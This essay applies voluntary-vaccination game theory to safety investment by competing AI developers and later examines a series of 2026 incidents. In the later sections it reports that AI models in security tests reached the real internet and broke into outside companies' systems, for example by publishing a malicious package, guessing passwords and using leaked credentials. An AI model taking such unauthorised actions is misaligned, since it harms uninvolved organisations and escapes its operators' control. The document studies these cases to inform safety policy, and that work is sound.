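# Voluntary vaccination games as a model of safety investment by competing AI developers

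## The vaccination game and the comparison with AI developers

A voluntary vaccination game is a mathematical model in which each person decides whether to take a vaccine, and everyone's risk of infection depends on how many others take it. Its main result is that when people choose freely, uptake, the share of the population that takes the vaccine, falls below the level that would be best for the population as a whole. This can happen even when everyone is careful and well informed, because each vaccination also protects other people, but the person deciding weighs its drawbacks only against their own benefit.

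Companies that build AI systems face a decision with some of the same features. Half a dozen firms might each sell access to a large AI model. Each could do more to test the model before release, watch how customers use it and secure the computers it runs on, but this would take money, staff and weeks of delay. If one firm skimps and its system causes a serious accident, the others may be harmed too. Customers may lose trust in all such products, a regulator may halt every firm's releases, or the system may directly damage another company. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, recounts a recent case of direct damage. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part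 in the test.

If safety investment is voluntary, AI developers may invest too little for the same reason that parents vaccinate too few children when vaccination is voluntary. Whether this happens depends on how much of the mathematics still applies when the players are firms rather than people.

### Games and epidemics

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and the result for each player depends on everyone's choices. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $3, and if both defect, each receives $1. If only one defects, the defector receives $10 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and receive $1. Their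 choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as it is here, since both would have received $3 if they had cooperated.

A spillover here means harm or benefit to one developer from another developer's incident or safety work. For example, if one firm publishes a good test for dangerous behaviour and its rivals adopt it, the rivals benefit. The break-in at Hugging Face was a harmful spillover.

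When one player takes protective measures, others may have less reason to protect themselves, or more. If one flatmate buys a fire extinguisher for the shared kitchen, a second extinguisher is worth less to the other flatmate. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, because each player gains less from protection as others protect themselves more. Choices are strategic complements when protection by others increases what a player gains from it. For example, locking the back door is worth little while a housemate leaves the front door unlocked, but much more once the housemate locks it.

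The game takes the basic reproduction number, R0, from epidemiology. R0 is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity. If R0 is 5, one case leads to 5 new cases, then 25, then 125. Suppose 80% of people are immune. On average, four of the five people a case would have infected are then immune, so each case produces only one more and the infection can no longer grow. Unprotected people also benefit because they rarely meet anyone infectious. This indirect protection is called herd immunity. The herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is the uptake above which an infection can no longer sustain itself.

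Gavi's *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices that fuel outbreaks* puts the threshold for measles at about 95%, which implies an R0 of around 20. It also describes a Texas county where the vaccination rate fell in five years from 96%, just above the threshold, to 81%, well below it. The largest American measles outbreak in a decade began in the same state.

### Deriving the equilibrium

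The standard form of the game comes from *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004). Bauch and Earn had childhood diseases in mind, where even a slight risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk from the disease once enough of the population is immune. The derivation below follows the step-by-step version in *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025).

Each person either takes a vaccine, which fully protects against the disease but carries some risk of illness, or goes without and risks infection. Only the ratio of the two harms matters for the decision, so set the harm of an infection to 1. The harm of vaccination on this scale is the relative cost, r, which is the burden of protection divided by the harm it prevents. A person who vaccinates loses r for certain, while a person who does not loses 1 with a probability that depends on the uptake, p.

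To find the probability, think of a population of constant size in which births balance deaths, parents have a share p of newborns vaccinated, and the disease has settled at a steady level. At a steady level each case infects exactly one other person. Since a case would infect R0 people if everyone were susceptible, the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. Newborns without the vaccine join this susceptible group at the birth rate times 1 − p. People leave it uninfected, by dying of something else, at the death rate times 1/R0. Birth and death rates are equal and cancel out, so the chance of getting through life without the infection is 1/R0 divided by 1 − p. The chance of catching it is the remainder:

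infection risk = 1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − p))

This holds up to the herd immunity threshold. Above it the disease dies out and the risk is zero.

Now compare the risk with r. While the risk is larger than r, an unvaccinated person would do better to vaccinate, and uptake rises. When the risk is smaller than r, a person choosing does better to go without, and uptake falls. Neither move pays when the two are equal, and that is the Nash equilibrium. Setting 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)) equal to r and solving for p gives:

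p* = 1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − r))

The threshold is 1 − 1/R0. Equilibrium uptake is lower by r/(R0(1 − r)), which is positive whenever vaccination has any cost (r > 0). Bauch and Earn concluded that self-interest might prevent the eradication of a disease that a vaccine could eliminate, and Tjikundi and Broom note that most later models share this feature.

### A worked example

Take an R0 of 5 and a relative cost of 0.2. These figures are an illustration, picked for easy arithmetic, and they estimate nothing about AI. (An R0 of 5 does happen to be the value for smallpox in Molina and Earn (2015), in *Game theory of pre-emptive vaccination before bioterrorism or accidental release of smallpox*. But they put the relative cost of the smallpox vaccine, a fairly dangerous one, at only about 3 in a million.)

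The herd immunity threshold is then 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Equilibrium uptake is 1 − 1/(5 × 0.8), or 75%. Molina and Earn also give a formula for the average cost to the population, which adds the cost of vaccination to the expected harm among unvaccinated people. The last column of the table uses the simplest form of this formula, which assumes that an outbreak is certain and that no emergency vaccination follows it.

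| Uptake | Infection risk without the vaccine | Cost of the vaccine | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 75% (equilibrium) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 78% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 80% (threshold) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The group's average cost is lowest, at 0.16, when 80% of people vaccinate. Voluntary uptake stops at 75%, where the average cost is 0.20, because beyond that point the cost of vaccinating exceeds the risk it removes. At 78% uptake, a person would accept a cost of 0.20 to avoid a risk of 0.09, and the person who completes herd immunity would accept the same cost to avoid a risk close to zero.

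That person's vaccination still greatly benefits everyone else. Below the threshold, lifetime infections per birth equal (1 − p) times the infection risk, which simplifies to 1 − p − 1/R0, so each additional vaccination prevents one infection. At the equilibrium, the newly vaccinated person would have had only a 0.2 chance of infection without the vaccine. The vaccine therefore costs 0.2 and provides a total benefit of 1, four fifths of which goes to other people. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* (2026) defines free riding in these terms, as occurring when the cost exceeds the private benefit but is lower than the private and external benefits combined.

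With no vaccine, the average cost would be 0.80. Free choice lowers it to 0.20, which is most of the way to the best possible 0.16 and the same as if everyone were forced to vaccinate. The remaining difference in cost is small, but one person in twenty still catches the disease when 75% of people are vaccinated, whereas it would disappear at 80%.

Equilibrium uptake falls quickly as the relative cost r rises. It is 60% when r is 0.5 and 33% when r is 0.7. Once r reaches 0.8, nobody vaccinates, because the risk of infection is only 0.8 even in an unvaccinated population. *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (Balabanova and Duong, 2024) proves that uptake also falls with r for another family of risk curves, which flatten out as uptake grows, so the direction of the effect does not depend on this particular disease model.

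Wang and colleagues address the objection that real parents do not solve equations. People judge a risk by what they have seen, so when a successful vaccine removes the cases that would have frightened them, vaccination becomes a lower priority, whether or not anyone intends to free ride. They also warn that the game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma only at high coverage, because at low coverage vaccinating is in a person's own interest. The historical evidence is mixed. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) finds examples that fit the theory in the declining coverage of the whooping cough vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and offers smallpox, which has been eradicated, as a contrast. Experiments on free riding test behaviour more directly, and they are relevant to firms as well as to people.

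### Putting developers in place of people

The translation is easy to write down.

| Vaccination game | AI developers |
|---|---|
| Person | Developer: a firm that builds or deploys AI systems |
| Vaccine | Safety investment, such as testing, monitoring and security |
| Infection | Incident: a failure that causes the firm a serious loss |
| Contact | Link, such as a shared supplier or access to each other's systems |
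| Relative cost, r | Cost of the safety investment divided by the loss it would prevent |
| Uptake, p | Share of developers that make the investment |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. Vaccination is a single yes-or-no choice with a well-studied effect, whereas a firm can spend any amount on safety, in many different ways, without knowing how well it will work. Everyone with an infection has the same disease, but AI incidents range from a chatbot giving bad legal advice to a break-in at another company, and one kind may not lead to more of the same. R0 would have to be the number of further incidents that one incident causes, and it is far from clear that such a number exists.

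Another difference is that the game above assumes a disease that is always present, whereas an outbreak among developers may never happen. Molina and Earn studied the decision to vaccinate now against a possible smallpox attack or laboratory leak, and put the probability of such a release at 1% over a lifetime. Someone making that decision weighs the infection risk against r divided by that probability, or 100r. Suppose, again for illustration, that the relative cost of a safety measure for a developer is 0.2 if an incident is certain to strike somewhere in the industry. A developer who puts the chance of an incident at one in ten should treat the relative cost as 2, and at that level the game predicts no investment at all. Disagreement about how likely AI accidents are can therefore affect investment far more than free riding does.

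In Bauch and Earn's game, the population is so large that each person can ignore the effect of their own choice on the spread of the disease. AI developers are few, and some run many systems that could harm one another. Such a firm is more like the head of a very large household who decides for all its members at once. Balabanova and Duong let a share of the population change its behaviour together, and they find that equilibrium uptake rises with the size of that share, because the group counts some of the protection it gives to its own members. Under their condition, uptake in the worked example is 77.5% if each such group makes up a tenth of the population and reaches the full 80% if each makes up a fifth. Free riding could therefore be weaker among a handful of large AI developers than among parents in a city, provided that much of the harm from a firm's own failures falls on its own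 products.

Published work has come close to this comparison in several ways. Graber models the July 2026 incident and names a vaccination game as the most similar model outside cyber-security. However, the players in Graber's model are the AI agents that chose whether to join the attack, not the companies that built them. As in the vaccination game, choices in Graber's basic model are strategic substitutes, because each additional attacker brings forward a discovery that all the agents can use, which makes waiting more attractive.

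The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal began a related body of work on interdependent security in 2003, in which the players are firms and institutions. They argued that one party's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk, so parties that decide separately invest too little overall. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents in finance and derives a theorem of underinvestment from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and large upfront costs probably cause the leading AI companies to do too little exploratory safety research. It calls joint research of this kind "essentially a public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it whoever pays.

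### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument about developers, the comparison rests on five premises.

1. Protection costs its buyer.
2. Protection also lowers the risk to others.
3. The more others protect themselves, the less one gains by protecting oneself.
4. Harm travels along contacts, so a player's position determines its exposure.
5. Another player's harm is never one's own gain.

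In the vaccination game, voluntary protection falls short of what is best for the group, and the shortfall matters most at the hubs, the players with the most links to others.

The first two premises produce the shortfall, because a player who bears the full burden of protection and receives only part of the benefit will tend to invest too little. Premise 3 governs how players respond to one another. If it holds, a firm that does more gives its rivals a reason to do less, which partly cancels out the extra effort of a few conscientious firms. If it fails and safety choices are strategic complements, an industry can still underinvest, but a few firms that move first might lead the rest to do more. Premise 4 is absent from Bauch and Earn's game, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. It comes from later versions set on networks, such as Tjikundi and Broom's, and the claim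 about hubs depends on it. Premise 5 has to be stated for competing companies, though it is obvious for parents, who gain nothing when a neighbour's child falls ill.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. In the race game of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that plays SAFE pays a fixed cost and advances more slowly than a team that plays UNSAFE. Because the teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, the safe team also loses customers. People who get vaccinated don't lose ground to the unvaccinated in this way, so a developer's relative cost may be higher than an estimate based on its safety budget alone.

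Whether protection lowers the risk to others (premise 2) depends on the kind of protection. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier of a large language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Safety training by the supplier benefits every firm downstream. Further training by one of those firms benefits that firm alone, so its rivals cannot free-ride on it. Deliberate attackers are a harder problem for the premise because they choose their targets. A well-defended firm may divert attackers to other firms, in which case its protection raises the risk to others and firms may collectively overinvest. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a study of AI and cyber-security, points to earlier research on networks in which targeting and strategic substitutes can reverse the usual finding of underinvestment.

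Premise 3 is contested within vaccination theory. It assumes complete protection, which shields the buyer from harm that starts with others as well as from the buyer's own failures. *The Vaccination Game* (2005) shows that with an imperfect vaccine the game "may change radically", from strategic substitutes to strategic complements, and come to resemble airline security, where one carrier's decision can lead the others to follow. Much AI safety work looks like partial protection, which prevents the buyer's own failure but not harm from elsewhere. For example, a firm can train its own model carefully, and another firm's agents could still break into its servers. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on which kind of protection developers mostly buy, which is a factual question.

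Premise 4 requires harm to spread by contact, so that harm to one unit makes the same harm more likely in the units linked to it, which can then pass it on. Incidents at several firms in the same week might instead have a common cause, such as a flaw at a shared supplier. The two are easy to confuse from outside. In Graber's study, most of the agents on a shared message board joined the attack within a day. The explanation that best fits the record is that public discoveries made attacking worthwhile for many agents at once, without attackers drawing others in, even though the pattern looks like contagion. If AI incidents mostly have common causes, a firm's choice of suppliers is a better guide to its exposure than its number of links to other firms.

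Premise 5 conflicts with how economists ordinarily model competition. In Tsoy's model, a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and grows when its competitors' costs rise, especially if their products are close substitutes. Those costs include losses from safety accidents, so a firm benefits from a rival's accident, at least as long as customers blame the rival and not the technology. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms that build on a supplier's AI model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, even though disregard for rivals' losses might be expected to worsen the shortfall. The supplier may still spend too little. These results cover everyday errors such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic accidents, which Tsoy sets aside.

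## Unequal contacts and who chooses to protect themselves

Everyone in Bauch and Earn's game runs the same risk, but in reality some have more contacts than others. A primary school teacher meets more people in a day than someone who works alone at home, and a company whose software runs inside hundreds of other firms has more ways to cause and suffer harm than one with a dozen customers. Network versions of the vaccination game let the number of contacts vary. This changes how many people are predicted to protect themselves and, unlike the basic game, makes it possible to predict which people will.

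In these models, each person is a node, and each contact that could pass on the infection is a link between two nodes. *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods* (Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues, 2019) defines a node's degree as the number of links it has. A hub is a node of high degree. Tjikundi and Broom measure how unequal the links are by dividing the standard deviation of the degrees by their average. This degree variability is zero when everyone has the same number of contacts, and it grows as a few hubs have a larger share of the links.

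A hub has more neighbours who might infect it, and once infected it has more neighbours to infect. The two effects multiply. In the model in *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* (Hota and Sundaram, 2017), whether an infection persists in a large network depends on the sum of the squared degrees (numbers of links) of the unvaccinated nodes. A node with 20 links therefore adds 16 times as much to the spread as a node with 5, but costs no more to vaccinate, so it is efficient to vaccinate hubs first when doses or money are short.

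### Infection on a network

Tjikundi and Broom take the disease of the basic game and let it travel only along links. Suppose an infectious person infects a given neighbour at rate β, recovers at rate γ and dies of something else at rate μ. Write X for the probability that a node is infectious, and F for the sum of these probabilities over all its neighbours. The infection then reaches an unvaccinated person at rate βF, while death from other causes arrives at rate μ. The chance that the infection comes first is

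risk at a node = βF / (μ + βF)

At the steady state, new infections at each node balance recoveries and deaths. This gives one equation for every node:

X × (1 + bF) = c × (1 − p) × F

Here p is uptake, b is β/μ, and c is β/(γ + μ), the transmission rate per link divided by the rate at which people leave the infectious state. If c is 1/3, an infected person infects about one in three susceptible neighbours. Each node's F depends on its neighbours' X, so a computer has to solve the equations together. The equilibrium is the uptake at which the risk without the vaccine, averaged over all nodes, equals the relative cost r.

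One case is simple enough to solve by hand. In a regular network every node has the same degree d, so every node has the same X, and F is d times X. The steady-state equation reduces to bF = cd(1 − p) − 1, which makes the risk 1 − 1/(cd(1 − p)). Setting this equal to r gives

p = 1 − 1 / (cd(1 − r))

This is the formula of the basic game with cd in place of R0, since an infected person with d contacts infects a share c of them, or cd people. So a network changes the basic result only if some people have more contacts than others.

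### Seven real networks

To measure the difference, Tjikundi and Broom solved the equations for seven real networks and compared each with an evenly mixing population of the same average degree. The last column of the table gives the relative cost at which uptake is the same in both.

| Network | Nodes | Average degree | Degree variability | Curves cross near r = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school, day 1 | 236 | 50.0 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
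| Primary school, day 2 | 238 | 46.6 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Village in Malawi | 86 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Conference | 403 | 47.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Facebook users | 4,039 | 43.7 | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| Government Facebook pages | 7,057 | 25.4 | 1.46 | about 0.3 |
| Artists' Facebook pages | 50,515 | 32.4 | 1.96 | about 0.3 |

In all seven networks, unequal contacts raised uptake when the relative cost of vaccination, r, was low and reduced it when r was high. In the Malawian village, uptake was higher than in the evenly mixed population up to an r of about 0.39 and lower beyond it. Nobody in the village vaccinated once r reached 0.59, whereas some people in the evenly mixed population still vaccinated until r reached 0.64. In the two school networks, where children had fairly similar numbers of contacts, uptake was almost the same as with even mixing.

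The three Facebook networks show the widest gaps, but they are the weakest evidence about disease because a mutual "like" between two artists' pages cannot transmit an infection. The networks of face-to-face contact have a variability of at most 0.64, and inequality has only a modest effect in them. The online networks may be the better guide for firms if a few suppliers serve nearly all of them.

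### Why the curves cross

A small example shows the reason. Suppose 20 people have 5 contacts each and 5 hubs have 20 contacts each. Every hub meets all 20 people, and nobody meets anyone in their own group. The average degree is 8 and the variability is 0.75. The comparison is a regular network of degree 8, with c at 1/3 in both. The uptakes below follow from Tjikundi and Broom's formulas, but the numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about AI.

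| Relative cost, r | Uptake, unequal network | Uptake, regular network |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 70% | 62.5% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 28% | 25% |
| 0.56 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.62 | 0% | 1% |

When vaccination has almost no downside, people keep getting vaccinated until the infection has nearly died out. That takes more vaccination in the unequal network, because its hubs keep the infection spreading at vaccination rates that would end it in the regular network.

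When the relative cost of vaccination is high, few people vaccinate, so the outcome depends on how high the average risk is without vaccination. If nobody vaccinates, a hub's risk is 79% and the risk of the other 20 people is 57%, for an average of 61%. In the regular network everyone's risk is 62.5%. The average is lower in the unequal network because a hub's extra contacts can raise its risk only so far, since risk cannot exceed 100%, while people with few contacts get the full benefit of having few. At a relative cost of 0.62, the average risk in the unequal network is therefore just too low for anyone to vaccinate.

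Everything so far depends on what Tjikundi and Broom call their key assumption, that people respond to the average risk in the population rather than their own. At r = 0.33 in the example, a hub's risk without the vaccine is 49%, well above the cost, yet half the hubs don't vaccinate. People who aren't hubs face a risk of 29%, which is below the cost, yet half of them do. Tjikundi and Broom think the assumption is often reasonable for people who have a general sense of how much disease is about but don't work out what their own contacts imply. They leave the case where people respond to their own risk to later work.

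### When people know their own position

The same equations show how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that hubs respond to the risk hubs face and everyone else responds to their own risk, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| | Uptake | Share of people ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.33, all respond to average risk | 50% | 17% |
| r = 0.33, each responds to own risk | 17% | 7% |
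| r = 0.62, all respond to average risk | 0% | 61% |
| r = 0.62, each responds to own risk | 14% | 23% |

Only hubs vaccinate in the second and fourth rows. At r = 0.33, about 85% of them do, so the population uses a third as many vaccines and has fewer than half as many infections. Uptake, which is usually used in the basic game, is a poor measure of success when contacts are unequal.

Self-interested vaccination still falls short of eliminating the infection. Vaccinating 91% of the hubs, which is 18% of the population, would eliminate it from this network. If no hubs were vaccinated, elimination would require vaccinating 73% of the population. Nearly 91% of the hubs vaccinate when r is 0.33, but only 69% do when r is 0.62, and the few remaining hubs are enough to sustain the infection.

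Hota and Sundaram prove a general version of this for infections that people can catch again after recovering. If v is the chance that a randomly chosen contact is infected and δ is the rate of recovery, an unvaccinated person with d contacts is infected a share dv/(δ + dv) of the time. This share rises with d, so if vaccination is worthwhile for someone with ten contacts, it is worthwhile for everyone with more. There is exactly one equilibrium, in which people vaccinate if they have more than a certain number of contacts and don't if they have fewer. A planner minimising total cost would also start with the people who have the most contacts, but would vaccinate more of those with fewer. In a numerical example where people had from 1 to 100 contacts, the planner protected everyone with two or more and some people with only one, whatever the vaccine cost, and infection almost vanished. When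 people chose for themselves, most of the cost to the population came from infections.

The proof assumes a network in which a node's degree is independent of its neighbours' degrees. Otherwise, someone with many contacts, most of them vaccinated hubs, could be safer than someone with a few unvaccinated ones. The proof does not require people to judge probabilities correctly. Hota and Sundaram find a single equilibrium of the same kind for people who overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, a pattern familiar from psychology. These people, however, vaccinate more than the standard model predicts when the burden of vaccination is small and less when it is large. As that burden approaches the burden of the disease, even people with very many contacts go unvaccinated.

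Hubs can also seek less protection than others even when they judge the odds correctly. *Dynamic Vaccination Game in A Heterogeneous Mixing Population* (Lu and Ouyang, 2019) models a fast outbreak during which people choose how much effort to put into getting vaccinated, at a cost that rises with the effort. People with more contacts usually make more effort. But when the cost is high, people with ten or more contacts make less effort than people with fewer, because the infection is likely to reach them first and even a large effort would reduce their risk only slightly.

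Timing mattered a great deal in the same study. In the main example, 79% of people were eventually vaccinated, but 18% caught the disease because many hubs fell ill before they were vaccinated. When Lu and Ouyang vaccinated the same share of people at random before the outbreak began, only about 0.2% were infected. This result is less reassuring than Hota and Sundaram's for protection that takes months to put in place, as much work on AI safety does, because a hub that waits for evidence of danger may wait too long even if it understands its position well.

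### Copying the neighbours

Most people probably don't calculate their risks, and may instead look at how their acquaintances fared. Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks*, simulated a flu-like disease in a population that learns this way. The better people in the simulation became at imitating success, the further uptake fell below the level that rational self-interest would produce. People who skip the vaccine and stay healthy look successful even if they were only lucky, so others copy them.

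Results were slightly better on networks, where vaccination was widespread over a range of low costs but collapsed past a critical cost. Rosenbloom interpreted this in Research & Development World to mean that self-interested people can defeat an epidemic, but that small changes in what they think a vaccine costs can undo their success. In the basic game, by contrast, uptake falls steadily as r rises, so a small error in r usually produces a small error in predicted uptake.

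Hubs help explain the high uptake at low cost. An unvaccinated hub is very likely to catch the disease, which gives it a reason to copy a vaccinated neighbour, and once it has vaccinated, many others can see that it stayed well. Ichinose and Kurisaku (2016), in *Positive and negative effects of social impact on evolutionary vaccination game*, say of the earlier findings that when the hubs vaccinate, the behaviour quickly spreads to the rest. In their own simulations of 1,600 people, uptake was highest in a scale-free network, which has a few hubs and many people with few contacts.

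They then let people follow the majority of their neighbours, regardless of how anyone had fared. In the scale-free network, this raised vaccine uptake when the relative cost was below 0.4 and reduced it when the cost was above 0.5, because conformity reinforced whatever most people were already doing. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, vaccination was seldom the majority choice to begin with, so conformity mostly suppressed it.

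*The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks* reports that when the vaccine was cheap, imitation increased coverage but also made epidemics larger, because people who copy their neighbours form clusters, and an infection can spread through an unvaccinated cluster. The advantage of scale-free networks also depends on a vaccine that works perfectly. With an imperfect vaccine, the hubs still spread the habit of vaccinating, but they can spread the disease faster. *The Evolutionary Vaccination Dilemma in Complex Networks* (2013) reports that when the vaccine was imperfect and the infection spread easily enough, these networks had fewer vaccinated people and more infections than networks in which everyone had a similar number of contacts.

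### The centre of a star

The models above have many players, each of whom has little effect alone. When there are only a few, each has to guess what particular others will do, and the hub may be the least likely to vaccinate. Yancheng Xiao's *Mixed Equilibrium Vaccination Patterns in a Contagion Network* (2018) shows this for a star network, in which one central player, the hub, is linked to all the others, and they are linked only to the hub.

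The smallest star has a centre and two outer players. In a made-up example, each unprotected player has a 20% chance of catching the infection from outside, an infected player always infects an unprotected neighbour, and r is 0.3. The group's expected loss is lowest when only the centre vaccinates. It is then 0.3 for the vaccine plus 0.2 for each outer player, or 0.7 in total. This is also an equilibrium, because the centre's risk without the vaccine would be 49%, which is above r, while each outer player's risk is only 20%, which is below it.

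In another equilibrium, however, both outer players vaccinate and the centre does not. The centre is safe from its neighbours, so it has no reason to vaccinate. Neither outer player drops out, because doing so would expose it to a 36% risk. The group's cost is 0.8. Neilson and Xiao (2018), in *Equilibrium vaccination patterns in incomplete and heterogeneous networks*, show that three-player networks can have equilibria like this, with too many vaccinations or with the right number in the wrong people. Counting the players who protect themselves would not reveal either mistake.

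If the players cannot agree on who should go first, each may instead vaccinate with some probability. In such a mixed equilibrium, every player must be indifferent between vaccinating and not, so everyone's risk without the vaccine must be exactly 0.3. An outer player faces a 20% risk from outside, and any further risk comes through the centre. The centre has to vaccinate only about 50% of the time to hold an outer player's total risk at 0.3. The centre faces the same 20% risk from outside but can also catch the infection from either neighbour, so the outer players have to vaccinate about 68% of the time to hold its risk at 0.3. The centre is therefore the least likely to vaccinate, even though its protection is worth the most to the group. The expected cost is 0.9, the same as forcing all three to vaccinate, which agrees with Xiao's general finding that the mixed equilibrium is as costly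 as an untargeted mandate.

It is uncertain whether real hubs hold back like this. In *Three Essays in the Economics of Vaccination*, Xiao compared the prediction with flu vaccination among American workers and found instead that workers in more central positions were more likely to be vaccinated. But the difference shrank when Xiao left out health care personnel, so much of it may reflect the habits and rules of one profession. A handful of AI developers is also much closer to a three-player game than a population of workers is, so the star is a more serious warning for developers than for the public.

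### What the model needs from its user

The equations work with any network, so the user has to determine which one applies. For a school, sensors can record who stood near whom. For a group of firms, someone would have to decide which relationships can carry harm and then map them. The average number of links per firm would not be enough, because networks with the same average can have higher or lower uptake. The map also has to stay accurate long enough to be useful. Chang and colleagues point out that a fixed network suits an epidemic only when the infection spreads much faster than contacts change.

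The transmission rate, c, matters at least as much. In the regular network of degree 8, at a relative cost of 0.33, uptake is 44% when c is 1/3. Halving c reduces uptake to zero, and doubling it raises uptake to 72%. Epidemiologists can estimate c for measles from many past outbreaks. An analyst of AI incidents who could estimate c only to within a factor of two could not say whether the model predicts widespread protection or none.

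Finally, anyone using the model has to know what the players know about who is linked to whom. In the unequal network of 25 people, changing only this knowledge lowered uptake from 50% to 17% and cut infections by more than half.

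## How one developer's incident reaches another

A network model of safety investment must specify which relationships can carry harm between developers, and the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence for identifying them. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Such similar accidents within two months look like an outbreak. If the accidents did spread between developers, a developer that protects itself also lowers the risk to others (premise 2), and its exposure depends on its contacts (premise 4). If they had another cause, both premises need other support.

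### Four routes and a test

In a contact process, each firm the harm reaches can pass it on. A computer worm spreads this way when it copies itself from a company's servers to its customers' servers, and from there to their customers. With a common cause, the same problem affects several firms without passing between them. For example, burglars may get into all ten offices that bought the same defective lock.

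Direct harm occurs when one firm's failure damages an organisation that has not failed in the same way and does not pass the damage on. For example, a crane might fall on the building next door. In a shared reaction, customers, investors or governments treat other firms differently because of one firm's incident, even though nothing has gone wrong at those firms.

One incident can precede another even when both have a common cause, so the order of events can't show which route was at work. A more useful test is whether preventing the first incident would have prevented the later harm. This is true of every route except a common cause. Of the other three, only a contact process allows the organisation harmed later to pass the same harm on, and a shared reaction is the one in which the harm depends on people hearing about the first incident.

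| Route | Would preventing the first incident have prevented the later harm? | What exposes a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact process | Yes, and any harm further along the chain | Its own links and its neighbours' links |
| Common cause | No | Reliance on the faulty supplier, tool or method |
| Direct harm | Yes | Being within reach of the failing system |
| Shared reaction | Yes | Resembling the failed firm in the eyes of outsiders |

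Premise 2 therefore holds for every route except a common cause, while Premise 4 holds in full only for a contact process. The earlier result that a hub with four times as many links adds sixteen times as much to the spread depends on the hub both catching the harm and passing it on.

### One vendor, four developers

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for leading developers before release. In some of its tests, a model has to break into the network of a made-up company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. In one test, the made-up company had the same name as a real website.

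The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the runs hit one company, whose name had made it a target, and the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of its live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the last run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

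The other three developers followed with their own disclosures. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Meta disclosed its case a day later, calling the breach similar to those other companies had already reported (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Google was last, on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

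Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue and says they "are not materially separate incidents". As the vendor, Irregular has an obvious interest in counting its mistakes as one, and its account is a little too simple. It traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the shared name. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, points out that Irregular's denial of any "sophisticated cyber action" fits poorly with how far Anthropic's model went to publish its package. Still, all the accounts agree on the unintended internet connection, which is enough to identify a common cause, since Gemini would have found the same connection open even if Claude had never left its test environment.

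The disclosures nevertheless looked as if incidents were spreading between developers. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's case as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the events look very different once the vendor is known, because one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four separate losses of control would be evidence about the models.

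The decision to look for incidents did spread between firms. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, in a separate incident. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later. Anthropic found its three incidents within another day and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular says it notified the other developers in late July. Searching affects incident counts as testing affects disease statistics, where recorded cases rise when more people get tested, whether or not more people are ill.

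### Why one developer's caution did not protect the rest

The case forms a star network, with Irregular at the centre and the four developers around it. In the vaccination game on a star, an infected outer player can infect the centre, and through it the other outer players, so each outer player's vaccine helps to protect the rest. In this case, harm travels only from Irregular to the developers, so a developer that avoids an incident does not protect the others.

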